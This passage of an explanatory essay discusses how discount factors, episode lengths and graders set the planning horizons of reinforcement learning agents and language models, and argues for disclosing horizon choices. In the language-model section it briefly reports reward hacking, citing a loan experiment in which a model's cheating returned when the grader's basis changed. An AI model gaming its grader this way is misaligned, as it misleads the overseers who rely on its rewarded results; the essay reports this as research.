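| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.1% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 3.6% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 24% |

With a 60-second horizon, a victory 20 minutes away had almost no direct influence on what the program learned. The program could still learn to play towards a win because the engineers also rewarded intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources.

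To measure the effect of the horizon, the team took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it at several different horizons. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the original agent, up to the longest ones tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Because the copies started out identical, this is fairly strong evidence that γ shaped the play. The last increase, to 840 seconds, may not have mattered much, though. A second full training run raised the horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet its agent won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That run also used the final version of the game and the software from the start, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

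The agent could learn to plan further ahead than two time spans in its training code, either of which could easily be mistaken for its planning horizon. Each update to the network traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, and the machines that ran the games sent in their data in 34-second segments. But each segment ended with the network's own estimate of the discounted reward still to come, so information about a later victory could pass back from segment to segment over many updates. How much that victory influenced earlier choices depended on γ.

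Once training ends, OpenAI Five no longer uses γ to choose its moves. The network turns what it observes into a move, so changing γ in the finished program would do nothing unless someone resumed training, as the engineers did. The horizon affects the finished program only through learned behavior that worked well at that γ in the situations that came up during training. Engineers rely on the same link between γ and learned behavior when they pick γ to give a physical controller a horizon of a certain number of seconds.

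Even in small game-like tasks, a list of discount factors may not describe how an agent behaves. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* also tests an agent that learns values at many discount factors and uses a second network to set the weight of each one for the current situation. In the task with the large prize that disappears, the second network gave more weight to discount factors that do worse on their own in about half the runs. The agent still collected the prize in every run, including some in which an ordinary agent with the same γ would have failed. Watching this agent play is therefore a better way to learn how far ahead it plans than reading its discount factors.

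### Recommenders

Recommenders choose which songs, videos or posts to show people. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) reports that companies almost always train them on short-term results, such as whether someone plays the recommended item. Researchers who have applied reinforcement learning to recommenders have often used short horizons too. Two earlier systems the paper mentions used γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 with one recommendation per step, so their effective horizons were about two and ten recommendations.

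Spotify, the audio streaming company, lengthened the horizon of its podcast recommendations to months. The obvious way to do this is to wait 60 days and credit each recommendation with whatever the listener did afterwards. But a single recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening, and the noise swamps it. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. They got round this by assuming that a recommendation matters mainly because it can start a habit with one particular show. The system then scores a show in three steps:

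1. It predicts how the listener will respond today.
2. It works out how that response would change the listener's history with the show.
3. It predicts how much more the listener will return to the show as a result.

Spotify tested this by showing the new recommendations to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Over 60 days, listening time from the recommendations rose by 81% among affected users. The shows people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they stick with, so the system recommends different shows when it uses the longer horizon. A company that judged recommendations only by whether people tried them could overlook the gain.

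New shows are harder, because nobody has listened to them for 60 days yet. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a follow-up system that updates its forecast of 60-day engagement as data from the first days of listening arrive. In a live test with recently released shows, 60-day engagement per recommendation shown rose by over 50%.

Other companies report much smaller effects. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system designed to maximise the long-run value of the relationship between viewers and video creators. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tested it on 20% of the users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the company considers large at its scale. These figures are not directly comparable with Spotify's, because they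 cover all use of a feed or app, while the 81% covers only the listening that came from certain recommendations. Kuaishou had earlier used the same system to raise revenue from live streams, so a company that adopts a longer horizon may be counting its income over a longer period rather than showing more concern for the viewer.

The length of the test matters as well as the length of the forecast. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers tested a system that rewards later engagement. The test ran on 1.5% of home feed traffic for three to four weeks. One measure was "successful sessions", which correlate with more active days over the previous two weeks. That correlation is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that producing more of these sessions will keep people coming back next year.

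*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a short test can mislead even when it measures retention correctly. In a simpler example with the same pattern, 100 casual and 100 loyal users join an app every week. Half the casual users and 90% of the loyal ones stay each week, so the app settles at 200 casual and 1,000 loyal users. A new algorithm then raises weekly retention to 80% for casual users and lowers it to 85% for loyal ones. The total climbs from 1,200 to about 1,218 by the fourth week, falls below 1,200 in the eleventh, and eventually settles at about 1,167. A company that tested the algorithm for four weeks would stop at the peak and adopt it, then lose users in the long run.

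### Why language models usually train with γ = 1

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, each token counts as an action and each response as an episode. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published methods, finds that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values.

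The reason is that the reward usually comes once, at the end, when a checker marks the answer right or wrong. If the response has T tokens and the final reward is R, the return from the first token is

γᵀ⁻¹R

so any γ below 1 penalises long answers. Suppose a model can guess in 100 tokens with a 10% chance of being right, or work the problem out in 1,000 tokens with a 95% chance. At γ = 0.99 the guess is worth about 0.037 and the full solution about 0.00004, so training would teach the model to guess. At γ = 1 the values are simply 0.10 and 0.95. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the expected return then equals the probability of a correct answer within the length limit, which is what the developers actually want.

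The usual argument for discounting endless tasks does not apply here, because every response ends. Training without discounting has a theoretical drawback, since most proofs that these methods converge assume γ < 1. However, Lee and Ryu (2025) analyze the γ = 1 case in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*.

In this setting, γ applies only to the tokens of one response, so γ = 1 does not mean the perfect impartiality between present and future that philosophers discuss. If a model recommends a pension in 300 tokens, γ = 1 ensures that the first token gets as much credit for the final score as the last one. It does not affect whether the score reflects how well off the user will be at 70.

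### Where a language model's horizon comes from

With γ at 1, rewards have equal weight until the episode ends, and anything that happens later has none. Suppose a coding agent earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests. It earns the same reward for a program that nobody can maintain next year as for a well-organised one, as long as both pass. Developers can reduce this problem with longer episodes, but a year-long episode is hardly practical.

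Changing what the grader looks at is usually easier than changing the discount factor. If a grader considers whether another programmer could extend the code, today's reward reflects problems that would arise next year. Similarly, a refusal to help with a bomb can earn approval within minutes, although the harm would come years later. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the cheating returned when the basis for approval changed, which shows that what the grader looks at can matter in practice. Their comparisons of MONA with ordinary training show that the training horizon can also matter in a language model.

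Length penalties control how long a model works on its answer. Yang and colleagues describe several. ThinkPrune gives no reward to a response that exceeds a token limit, and tightens the limit as training goes on. DAPO takes off more reward the further a response overruns. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. None of these methods lowers the weight of a harm in 2050, but a tight limit might still lead a model to overlook such a harm, because thinking through later consequences takes tokens.

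γ can affect a language model's behaviour when developers do set it below 1. In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), a small model with 1.7 billion parameters had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and learned after each guess whether the hidden number was larger or smaller. Lower discount factors led to fewer guesses and pushed the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs at most six guesses. If γ is 0.9 per guess, for example, success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 and success on the twenty-fifth only 0.08, whereas at γ = 1 both are worth the same. GRPO, a popular training method, cannot use γ in this way, so teams that rely on it adjust the maximum number of turns instead. Here γ taught the model to finish quickly. In a game with no consequences after the last guess, the experiment could not show whether it also changed how much the model cares about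 later events.

### Choices between sooner and later money

Researchers have tried to measure language models' patience directly, mostly with questions that psychologists use on people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They summarised the answers with the k of hyperbolic discounting, counting delay in days:

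| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 due in 160 days |
|---|---|---|
| People in a 1999 study (control group) | 0.013 | $32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $71 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $80 |

They conclude that the models discount three to eight times less steeply than people do. The lower figure comes from a small model that they told to answer as a heroin patient. For models given no role, the range is about five to eight. That is patient by human standards, but at the 2% a year that many economists recommend, the $100 would be worth $99.

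The result doesn't hold under a different method. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers also raised or lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. With this method, Qwen3-4B had an average k of 0.076, about 30 times the first estimate and well above the human figure. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only eight of the 27 questions, with an average k of 0.084.

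The models made stranger choices when asked to explain their reasoning first. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week because, it said, the money would be available immediately. In the role of a heroin patient, it gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 now whether the alternative was $924 or $925 later, but it chose the $47 in the first case and the $925 in the second. In the same role, Qwen3-8B was willing to wait 117 days for $54 instead of taking $54 at once, explaining that the wait would be practice in controlling its impulses.

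Answers like these make it doubtful that the model has a discount rate to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar result for other models. A person who discounts in any normal way becomes more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several that reason at length before answering, didn't show this pattern consistently. An analyst could still estimate a discount rate by fitting a curve to their choices, but the estimate would predict little.

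### Choices under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test with right answers. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, and most versions stated a deadline by which the money had to be useful. If that deadline is between one and five years away, the larger sum arrives too late, so the model should take the $20,000 whatever its discount rate.

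Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the late money every time or almost every time. Most of the small open models, with around 4 billion parameters or fewer, chose it less than half the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, chose it in about half its answers. This was because it nearly always picked whichever option came first, so swapping the order reversed its choice.

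The researchers suspect that the Claude models follow a rule of thumb of taking the early money for any deadline under ten years and the late money otherwise. But a model that reasoned perfectly about the deadlines would produce the same pattern, because the larger sum arrives in ten years. Their better evidence comes from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time. At those deadlines, the smaller Claude models' answers depended largely on the order of the options, while Opus 4.7's did not.

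With no deadline, Opus 4.7 took the later money 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 88% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 took it 94% of the time when the early option was presented first and 17% when the late option was. Even the consistent answers are little help in placing a model in the disputes over discounting, because choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months requires only a discount rate below about 18% a year. Stern, at 1.4%, and Nordhaus, at 5.5%, would both wait. Researchers would need to offer much smaller premiums over much longer periods to tell which of them a model resembles, and preferably ask about harm to other people as well as money for oneself.

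None of these results suggests that γ determines how patient a model is. If the models were trained with γ = 1, as in nearly all published methods, γ cannot explain why their answers differ or why one model's k rises thirtyfold when the questions change. The training text, the graders' preferences and the wording of the prompt are all more likely causes, but none of these studies separates their effects.

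### Changing a model's patience after training

Instructions in the prompt can shift a model's choices without further training. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments on human patience and compared several models' answers with those of a sample of people. They measured how much each model's apparent time preference changed between a prompt that emphasised the future and one that emphasised the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt emphasised the future, but they adjusted less well to who was asking or where that person lived. The models that handled the prompts correctly also tended to favour the future when they answered for themselves as AI decision-makers.

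A company that wants a patient financial assistant may influence its behavior more with one sentence in its instructions than with anything in the training code. But a user or another company can write the opposite sentence, which may make the assistant impatient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the internal activity of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each of its 36 layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that separates short-term from long-term answers, then added a multiple of it while the model was running. The best setting, in layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would turn an even choice into roughly 77 to 23. When the model wrote freely, pushing the activations one way produced advice about dealing with emergencies first, and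 pushing them the other way produced more talk of strategy. Stronger pushes made the text worse.

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, but the researchers could most easily read the difference between short-term and long-term answers at layer 26. So the layer where an engineer finds a clear sign of a model's time preference may not be the place to change it. The researchers describe the steering evidence as suggestive, which seems right for one small model and a set of forced choices. They leave multi-turn conversations and work by agents to later research.

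### From stated choices to actions

All these measurements are limited because the money is imaginary and the choices have no consequences. A model that chooses to wait ten years for a hypothetical $100,000 may still, as a coding agent, skip documentation that would save its users a week of work next month. The reverse may also happen. People's answers to hypothetical questions imperfectly predict how much they save, and there is less reason to expect answers to match behavior closely in a system whose answer can change with the order of the options.

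A better test would train copies of one model with different episode lengths, graders or discount factors. Researchers could give each copy long tasks in which a shortcut saves effort early but causes trouble later, and count how often it takes the shortcut. OpenAI Five's engineers did something close to this for a game, and the guessing-game experiment was a very small version for a language model. Without such tests on long practical work, the claim that graders and episode endings set a language model's horizon rests mostly on reasoning about how training works, with support from a few experiments like the loan task.

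The figures the town should check before buying a system to manage its groundwater depend on the type of system. If a controller learned to set the pumping limit from monthly rewards alone, the town should check its γ. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about eight years, and the town should expect the pumping to reflect that horizon unless the engineers chose the final version by a longer-term measure. If a recommender suggests water-saving habits to households, the town should check how many weeks ahead it predicts their behaviour and how long the company ran its test.

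If a language model drafts the pumping plan, it was probably trained with a γ of 1, but that doesn't show how it will weigh the aquifer's future. The town would learn more from what the graders rewarded, when the training tasks ended and what the town itself told the model about later years. It could also test the finished system on a plan that lowers the water level after one, ten or fifty years, presenting the options in both orders each time. If the recommendation changes with the order but not with the date, the system has no stable time horizon that the town can rely on.

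## Whether developers should disclose and justify their horizon choices

A town buying an agent to manage its groundwater can check the agent's discount factor, graders and test length only if the developer discloses them, and few developers do. Government agencies usually publish their discount rates. AI developers could publish their horizon choices too, but it is less obvious that the public would learn much from them.

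### The case for disclosure

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, makes the fullest argument for disclosure. It describes four risky choices in designing a reinforcement learning system: how far ahead the agent plans ("scoping the horizon"), what earns a reward, what information the agent receives, and whether it learns alongside other agents.

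Their example is a self-driving car. If its horizon is too short, it may brake hard just before a stop sign. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if it looks only one second ahead, it starts braking 14 metres from the sign and has to slow down at about 7 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. If it looks five seconds ahead, it starts at about 69 metres and needs only a fifth of the braking force. But if the horizon is too long, the car may crawl along well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles away. Much of the harm from both mistakes falls on other drivers, who have to react to sudden stops or get stuck behind a slow car.

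Gilbert and colleagues don't think longer horizons are generally better. They point out that social media recommenders have very short horizons, which makes it hard for them to distinguish what people value from what merely holds their attention. But a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to recognise when someone is about to log off and show them something to keep them online. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the white paper, describes the general danger in *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects: agents can "externalize costs depending on the defined horizon". The white paper therefore recommends that designers record the horizon they chose and the alternatives they rejected, so that regulators, courts and the people affected can examine the choice.

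### The argument from inductive risk

A more general argument from the philosophy of science applies here. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and someone has to decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. The risk of such a mistake is called inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make earlier in their work, such as how to classify ambiguous tissue samples in a study of whether a chemical causes cancer.

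An engineer who sets an agent's horizon is deciding which group bears the risk of a mistake, even if the only aim is to make training more stable. Suppose an agent controls a town's groundwater pumping, and hydrologists think there is a 30% chance that pumping at the current rate will turn the wells salty in ten years. If the agent's horizon is long enough to count that damage, it may cut pumping now, with a 70% chance that farmers will lose income to prevent something that would not have happened. If its horizon is two years, it will keep pumping, with a 30% chance that later residents will lose their wells.

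This shows that the choice involves values, but not that the engineer owes anyone an explanation. That conclusion also depends on the premise that people are entitled to reasons when someone else decides which risks they will bear. The premise seems right for the farmers and the later residents, who can't opt out of the town's water policy. It is much less persuasive for people who play against a game program, since they can stop.

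Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. An engineer could likewise show the town how the agent behaves at several horizons and let the council choose. But this would also require disclosure, so Jeffrey's reply doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the horizon private.

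### What a Reward Report contains

The white paper proposes a new kind of document called a Reward Report. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template and four worked examples. The template has six parts: basic details of the system, its goals, the people and institutions it affects, its technical design, its test results and the plans for maintaining it. The designer has to state the planning horizon twice, once in explaining the system's goals and once in describing the environment it learns in.

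Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a finished model's recommended uses, its performance and any known ethical problems. A Reward Report describes the problem the developer set the system to solve. The developer writes the first version before deployment and updates it afterwards. The report includes a log of changes and a list of events that should prompt a revision, such as a rise in complaints. These updates matter because the side effects of a horizon choice may take months to appear, so a model card written at launch would not include them.

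The most detailed example is a hypothetical system at a motorway exit near Oakland, California, which smooths traffic by advising self-driving cars when to speed up, slow down or change lanes. It acts every 0.2 seconds and uses a γ of 0.999. Gilbert and colleagues convert this into clock time: a reward loses half its weight in about 700 steps, or slightly over two minutes. They also describe each training run as lasting one hour, or 1,800 steps, but an hour contains 18,000 steps of that length. A reward at the end of a run would keep about 17% of its weight after 1,800 steps, but practically none after 18,000. Readers can catch the mistake only because the report gives the length of both a step and a run.

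In this example, a limit on distance matters more than the discount factor. The training simulation first covered 500 metres of road, and engineers extended it to 800 metres when the system did worse on the real road than in simulation. A car at the target speed crosses 800 metres in 32 seconds, after which the agent gives no weight to what happens to the car. In the story, the system holds back diesel vehicles near the exit, so their drivers take residential streets in a neighbouring town, where people complain about noise and pollution. Officials use the log of changes to work out what went wrong and set up a taskforce. The deployment is fictional, so it only illustrates how a Reward Report could help.

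The report justifies the length of the road and the training run by saying that normal traffic patterns need that much room and time to develop. It gives no reason for choosing a γ of 0.999.

The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, does better. The site's horizon is a single step, so it ranks films by how much it predicts a user will like them now and ignores any effect on what the user watches later. Gilbert and colleagues explain that the site isn't meant to change people's viewing habits, and that its data are too coarse to detect such changes because people often rate films long after seeing them. Readers can understand these reasons and dispute them. For example, a tenth of each film's score depends on how many ratings it received in the past ten days, so displaying a film prominently this week may raise its ranking next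 week, even if no one intends this.

The other two reports cover BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, and MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. Both omit the planning horizon in the two places where the template calls for one. Outsiders may have found the horizon hard to determine. Meta, for example, had not said publicly how often it would retrain BlenderBot.

### What developers publish now

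Four years later, no company seems to have published a Reward Report on its own system, and the project's website, Reward Reports, doesn't name any adopters. In *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a unit on the idea in Hugging Face's free online course, Lambert writes that companies are largely unregulated, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public". The public can do little when a company doesn't release the information, as the BlenderBot report shows.

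Companies sometimes publish horizons in research papers. OpenAI gave the discount factors for its Dota 2 program, and Spotify explained why it looks 60 days ahead. Rawat still considers a 2019 Facebook paper the clearest public account of how a company runs reinforcement learning in a live product. Facebook's system decides, among other things, which notifications to send. It records several business measures, and engineers choose how to weight them when they train an agent. They can therefore train agents with quite different goals from the same records, and an outsider who knew only the discount factor could not tell which goal Facebook had chosen.

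Companies that release large language models usually publish system cards, which mostly report safety and capability tests. The cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025, describe training only in general terms and give neither a discount factor nor an episode length. This omission matters less than it seems, because the discount factor is usually 1 for these models and their horizons depend more on what the graders reward.

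OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, may be a better place to disclose a language model's horizon. In *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, published in Interconnects, Lambert welcomed the spec because it helps people tell whether a strange behaviour is intended or a side effect. A company could use such a document to say how much weight its graders should give to harm that appears a year or a decade after a conversation. Users could then complain if the model behaved differently.

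### A discount factor without its units

Critics of disclosure can fairly object that people learn almost nothing from γ alone. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* shows how even a careful disclosure can mislead. The study trains an agent to recommend temperature and blood pressure targets for patients. The agent's main reward is 50 points if the patient is alive after 28 days and −50 if not. The researchers chose a γ of 0.99 and explained that this gives late deaths "nearly equal importance" to early ones.

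That is more explanation than most developers give. But the agent makes a decision every two hours, so a γ of 0.99 amounts to about 0.89 a day. At the first decision, a death after a week of treatment has 43% of the weight of an immediate one, and a death after 28 days has only 3%. Knowing the time step therefore lets readers check the researchers' reason, which holds for a patient who needs treatment for a day but not for one who needs it for several weeks.

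The term "discount rate" can cause confusion. The white paper's glossary uses it for the multiplier, as many engineers do, but an economist who read that an agent had a discount rate of 0.99 would probably take it to mean 99% a year.

Besides γ, a developer should disclose the time step and how much weight an outcome keeps after a day, a year and ten years. The developer should also describe the rewards. A self-driving car, for example, crawls to save fuel only if saving fuel earns a reward, and Pitis proved that a designer can use rewards to offset the effect of any discount factor.

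### Whether tests would tell people more

Testing the finished system may be better than reading about its training, especially if the system is a language model. Even for a simple controller, a test would show whether it had learned what its designer intended.

However, nobody can observe the effects of ten years' pumping before the agent goes into use. Testers can simulate those years, but they have to know what to look for, and a disclosed horizon shows them where harm is most likely to go unnoticed. In the motorway example, the trouble appeared outside the stretch of road the engineers simulated. If the engineers had told the neighbouring town that the system ignored everything beyond 800 metres, its officials would have had good reason to count lorries on their own streets.

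A test of the finished system also doesn't show which alternatives the developer rejected. Suppose a longer horizon would have protected the wells but delayed the product by three months. The town would want to know that but couldn't find out by testing the version it bought. Disclosure and testing therefore work best together.

### Trade secrets and unread reports

Knowing the horizon alone is unlikely to help a competitor much, though a company may object that it is a trade secret. OpenAI and Spotify published theirs voluntarily. The exact weights in a reward function may be more useful to competitors. People could also exploit a published cutoff. If an electricity supplier knew that household agents ignored all costs after 48 hours, it could offer a discount today and charge a fee on the third day. But a supplier could discover the cutoff anyway by experimenting, which few households could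 do. A developer could reasonably publish the horizon in calendar time, with the reasons for it, and show the exact weights only to a regulator.

The complaint that nobody will read these documents is harder to answer. Two of the four worked reports left out the horizon, even though their writers had good reason to show the template at its best. If a law required every developer to fill in such a form, many would probably copy a standard sentence about balancing short-term and long-term rewards.

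A disclosure doesn't need many readers, though. A single analyst at a think tank pointed out the loss in EPA's own figures for its vehicle repeal. It also helps if someone has a duty to read the disclosure. In the motorway example, the state transport department and two cities' public works departments meet every six weeks to review the system.

The duty should also be narrow, perhaps applying only where another plausible horizon would change decisions that affect people who didn't choose the system. This would exempt systems that balance pendulums or play video games, but not those that manage groundwater. Where the duty applies, developers should report how decisions change at one other horizon, much as US agencies report results at two discount rates. Freeman and Groom advise the British Treasury against such comparisons, but a developer could report the comparison and still commit to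 one horizon for actual decisions. Training a second version of a small controller is cheap. Doing the same for a large language model could be too expensive, so the developer might have to compare smaller models or different instructions instead.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of disclosure. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to include in its technical documentation the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is "designed to optimise for", and the relevance of its parameters. A discount factor or cutoff fits this description well. But the annex doesn't mention time horizons, so a provider might write that its agent minimises costs without saying over what period.

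Customers and the public have no right to see this documentation. The provider keeps it for ten years and shows it to national authorities on request. For some systems, an independent body also checks it before the product goes on sale. Customers get instructions for use, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the part AI played.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) summarises the new dates. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), an official timeline, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

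| Duty under the AI Act | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | National authorities | From 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | National authorities and independent checkers | From August 2028 |
| Documentation for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office on request, with a shorter version for companies that build on the model | Since August 2025 |
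| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | The people concerned | Since 2 August 2026 |

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Developers of these models must document their key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The office could therefore already ask a company how long its training episodes last and whether its graders consider later harm.

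Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. She argues that the rules for high-risk systems demand too much, so she would presumably oppose a further disclosure requirement. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the amendments simplify the duties of smaller organisations, which may include many of the firms that make agents for homes and towns.

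The Act would apply to the town's groundwater agent only if the agent counted as high-risk. AI used in the water supply is high-risk when it is a safety component, and an agent that sets a monthly pumping limit may not be one. But if the town turned a general-purpose model into a safety system for its waterworks, the town could take on the provider's duties and have to write the documentation itself.

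State laws in the United States are further from requiring developers to disclose horizons. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers the most powerful models. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law mentions horizons. To protect trade secrets, the first law lets a developer black out sensitive passages if it describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keeps the full text for five years. A law on horizon choices could use the same rule.

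### A disclosure for a household energy agent

Energy is a good test case because the effects of a horizon choice range from minutes to decades. Gilbert and colleagues want designers of energy systems to list the alternatives and tell regulators how each would change the service over time. A disclosure for a hypothetical agent that runs the battery and electric heating in a rented house could look like this.

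| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Time step | The agent makes a decision every 15 minutes. |
| Objective | It minimises the tenant's electricity bill while keeping the house at the temperature the tenant sets. It treats each full use of the battery as costing 50p in wear. |
| Horizon | It counts all costs in full for the next 48 hours (γ = 1 for 192 steps) and gives later costs no weight, apart from battery wear. |
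| Battery wear | A new battery will cost the landlord £4,000 in about ten years. The present one lasts 6,000 cycles, so each cycle uses up 67p of that sum, which is worth 50p today at 3% a year. |
| People affected after 48 hours | The landlord pays for the next battery. Later tenants may inherit a worn one. Neighbours may need a stronger local grid if many agents charge at once, and the agent gives this no weight. |
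| Alternatives tried | In simulation, the tenant saved £205 a year with a 24-hour cutoff, £240 with 48 hours and £238 with seven days. |
| Reason for 48 hours | Price forecasts for later days were too poor to help. |
| Reason for 3% | This is a value judgment. The developer chose a rate close to what the landlord could earn on safe savings. |
| Test of the finished agent | The agent avoided a £5 charge due in 47 hours. It ignored one due in 49 hours until the charge came within the cutoff. |
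| Next review | The developer will review the figures every year, and sooner if battery prices change by more than 10%. |

The 48-hour cutoff is a technical choice, since the developer can compare how much money each cutoff saves. The 3% rate is not, because it divides money between the tenant and the landlord. Suppose the agent could use the battery for one extra cycle a day, buying cheap electricity at night and saving the tenant 40p in the evening:

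| How the agent treats battery wear | Cost per cycle | Whether it runs the extra cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0p | Yes |
| Discounts it at 7% | 34p | Yes |
| Discounts it at 3%, as disclosed | 50p | No |
| Does not discount it | 67p | No |

At discount rates above about 5.2%, the battery would run extra cycles, saving the tenant another £146 a year but using up about 6% of the life of the landlord's battery each year. A tenant who saw only "γ = 1" on a specification sheet would not know that the developer had decided this in the landlord's favour.

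## Who should set the horizon of a deployed agent

A tenant who reads the household energy agent's disclosure learns that the developer chose 3%, but not why the developer should be the one to choose. The organisation that deploys an agent, the person who uses it, and public bodies such as regulators and legislatures also have a claim to set its horizon. The strength of each claim depends mostly on who lives with the results, so it helps to compare two very different agents.

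One example is a savings agent that moves money from a user's current account into a pension. At a return of 3% after inflation, £1,000 saved today becomes about £2,430 in 30 years. An agent with monthly steps and a γ of 0.99 values that future sum at about £65 today, so it never saves. With a γ of 0.999, the agent values the same sum at about £1,690, so it saves. In both cases, the user bears nearly all the consequences.

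The other agent runs a reservoir that supplies a valley with water and electricity. Silt is filling the reservoir, and the agent can flush some of it out by releasing water that would otherwise turn the turbines. Suppose a flush this year would lose £1 million of electricity but preserve storage worth £10 million in 80 years. That benefit is worth about £2.05 million today at a discount rate of 2% and £940,000 at 3%, so the agent flushes only at the lower rate. The people in the valley never agreed to either rate, and most of those who will need the storage have not been born.

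### The developer and the organisation that deploys the agent

Knowing how to set an agent's horizon does not give a developer the right to choose one for strangers. The developer's best argument is that nobody else can set it. The developer knows what the training rewarded and can usually retrain the system, whereas a bank that buys the savings agent may not even know that it has a discount factor. OpenAI concedes something similar about rights in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If the company trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also doesn't expect more intelligent models to remove the problem, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make.

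The organisation that deploys the agent knows the local circumstances and has to answer for the results. If the reservoir runs dry, the power company will probably face the regulator before the software firm does. But the deploying organisation's own interests can make it favour a horizon that is too long or too short. A bank gains from a patient savings agent if it earns fees on pension balances, but from an impatient one if it earns more from card spending. A power company whose licence ends in twelve years gains little from storage that will matter in eighty years, unless the licence requires it to look after the reservoir.

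OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives businesses that build on its models broad freedom, on the grounds that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. This reasoning is sensible for savings agents, since a dissatisfied user can move to another bank. It does not extend to people living in the valley in 2106, who will be unable to go back and choose another power company.

### The user

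A savings agent puts the user's own money toward the user's own old age, so the user has by far the strongest claim to set its horizon. The main weakness of this claim is present bias. A user who decides each month whether to start saving may put it off every time and reach 65 with nothing saved.

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi found a remedy that leaves the user in charge. At an American company, employees who had turned down advice to start saving more right away were offered a plan that would raise their pension contributions at each future pay rise. They could leave it at any time. Most joined, and over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. Although these employees weren't a random sample, their choices suggest that a savings agent may learn more about what its user wants by asking about next year's pay rise than about this month's pay.

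Autonomy is a much weaker argument when the agent manages a reservoir. The user is an engineer, or perhaps the farmers who need water this summer. They are entitled to a say, but their right to run their own lives doesn't include a right to use up stored water that other people will need.

### Public bodies

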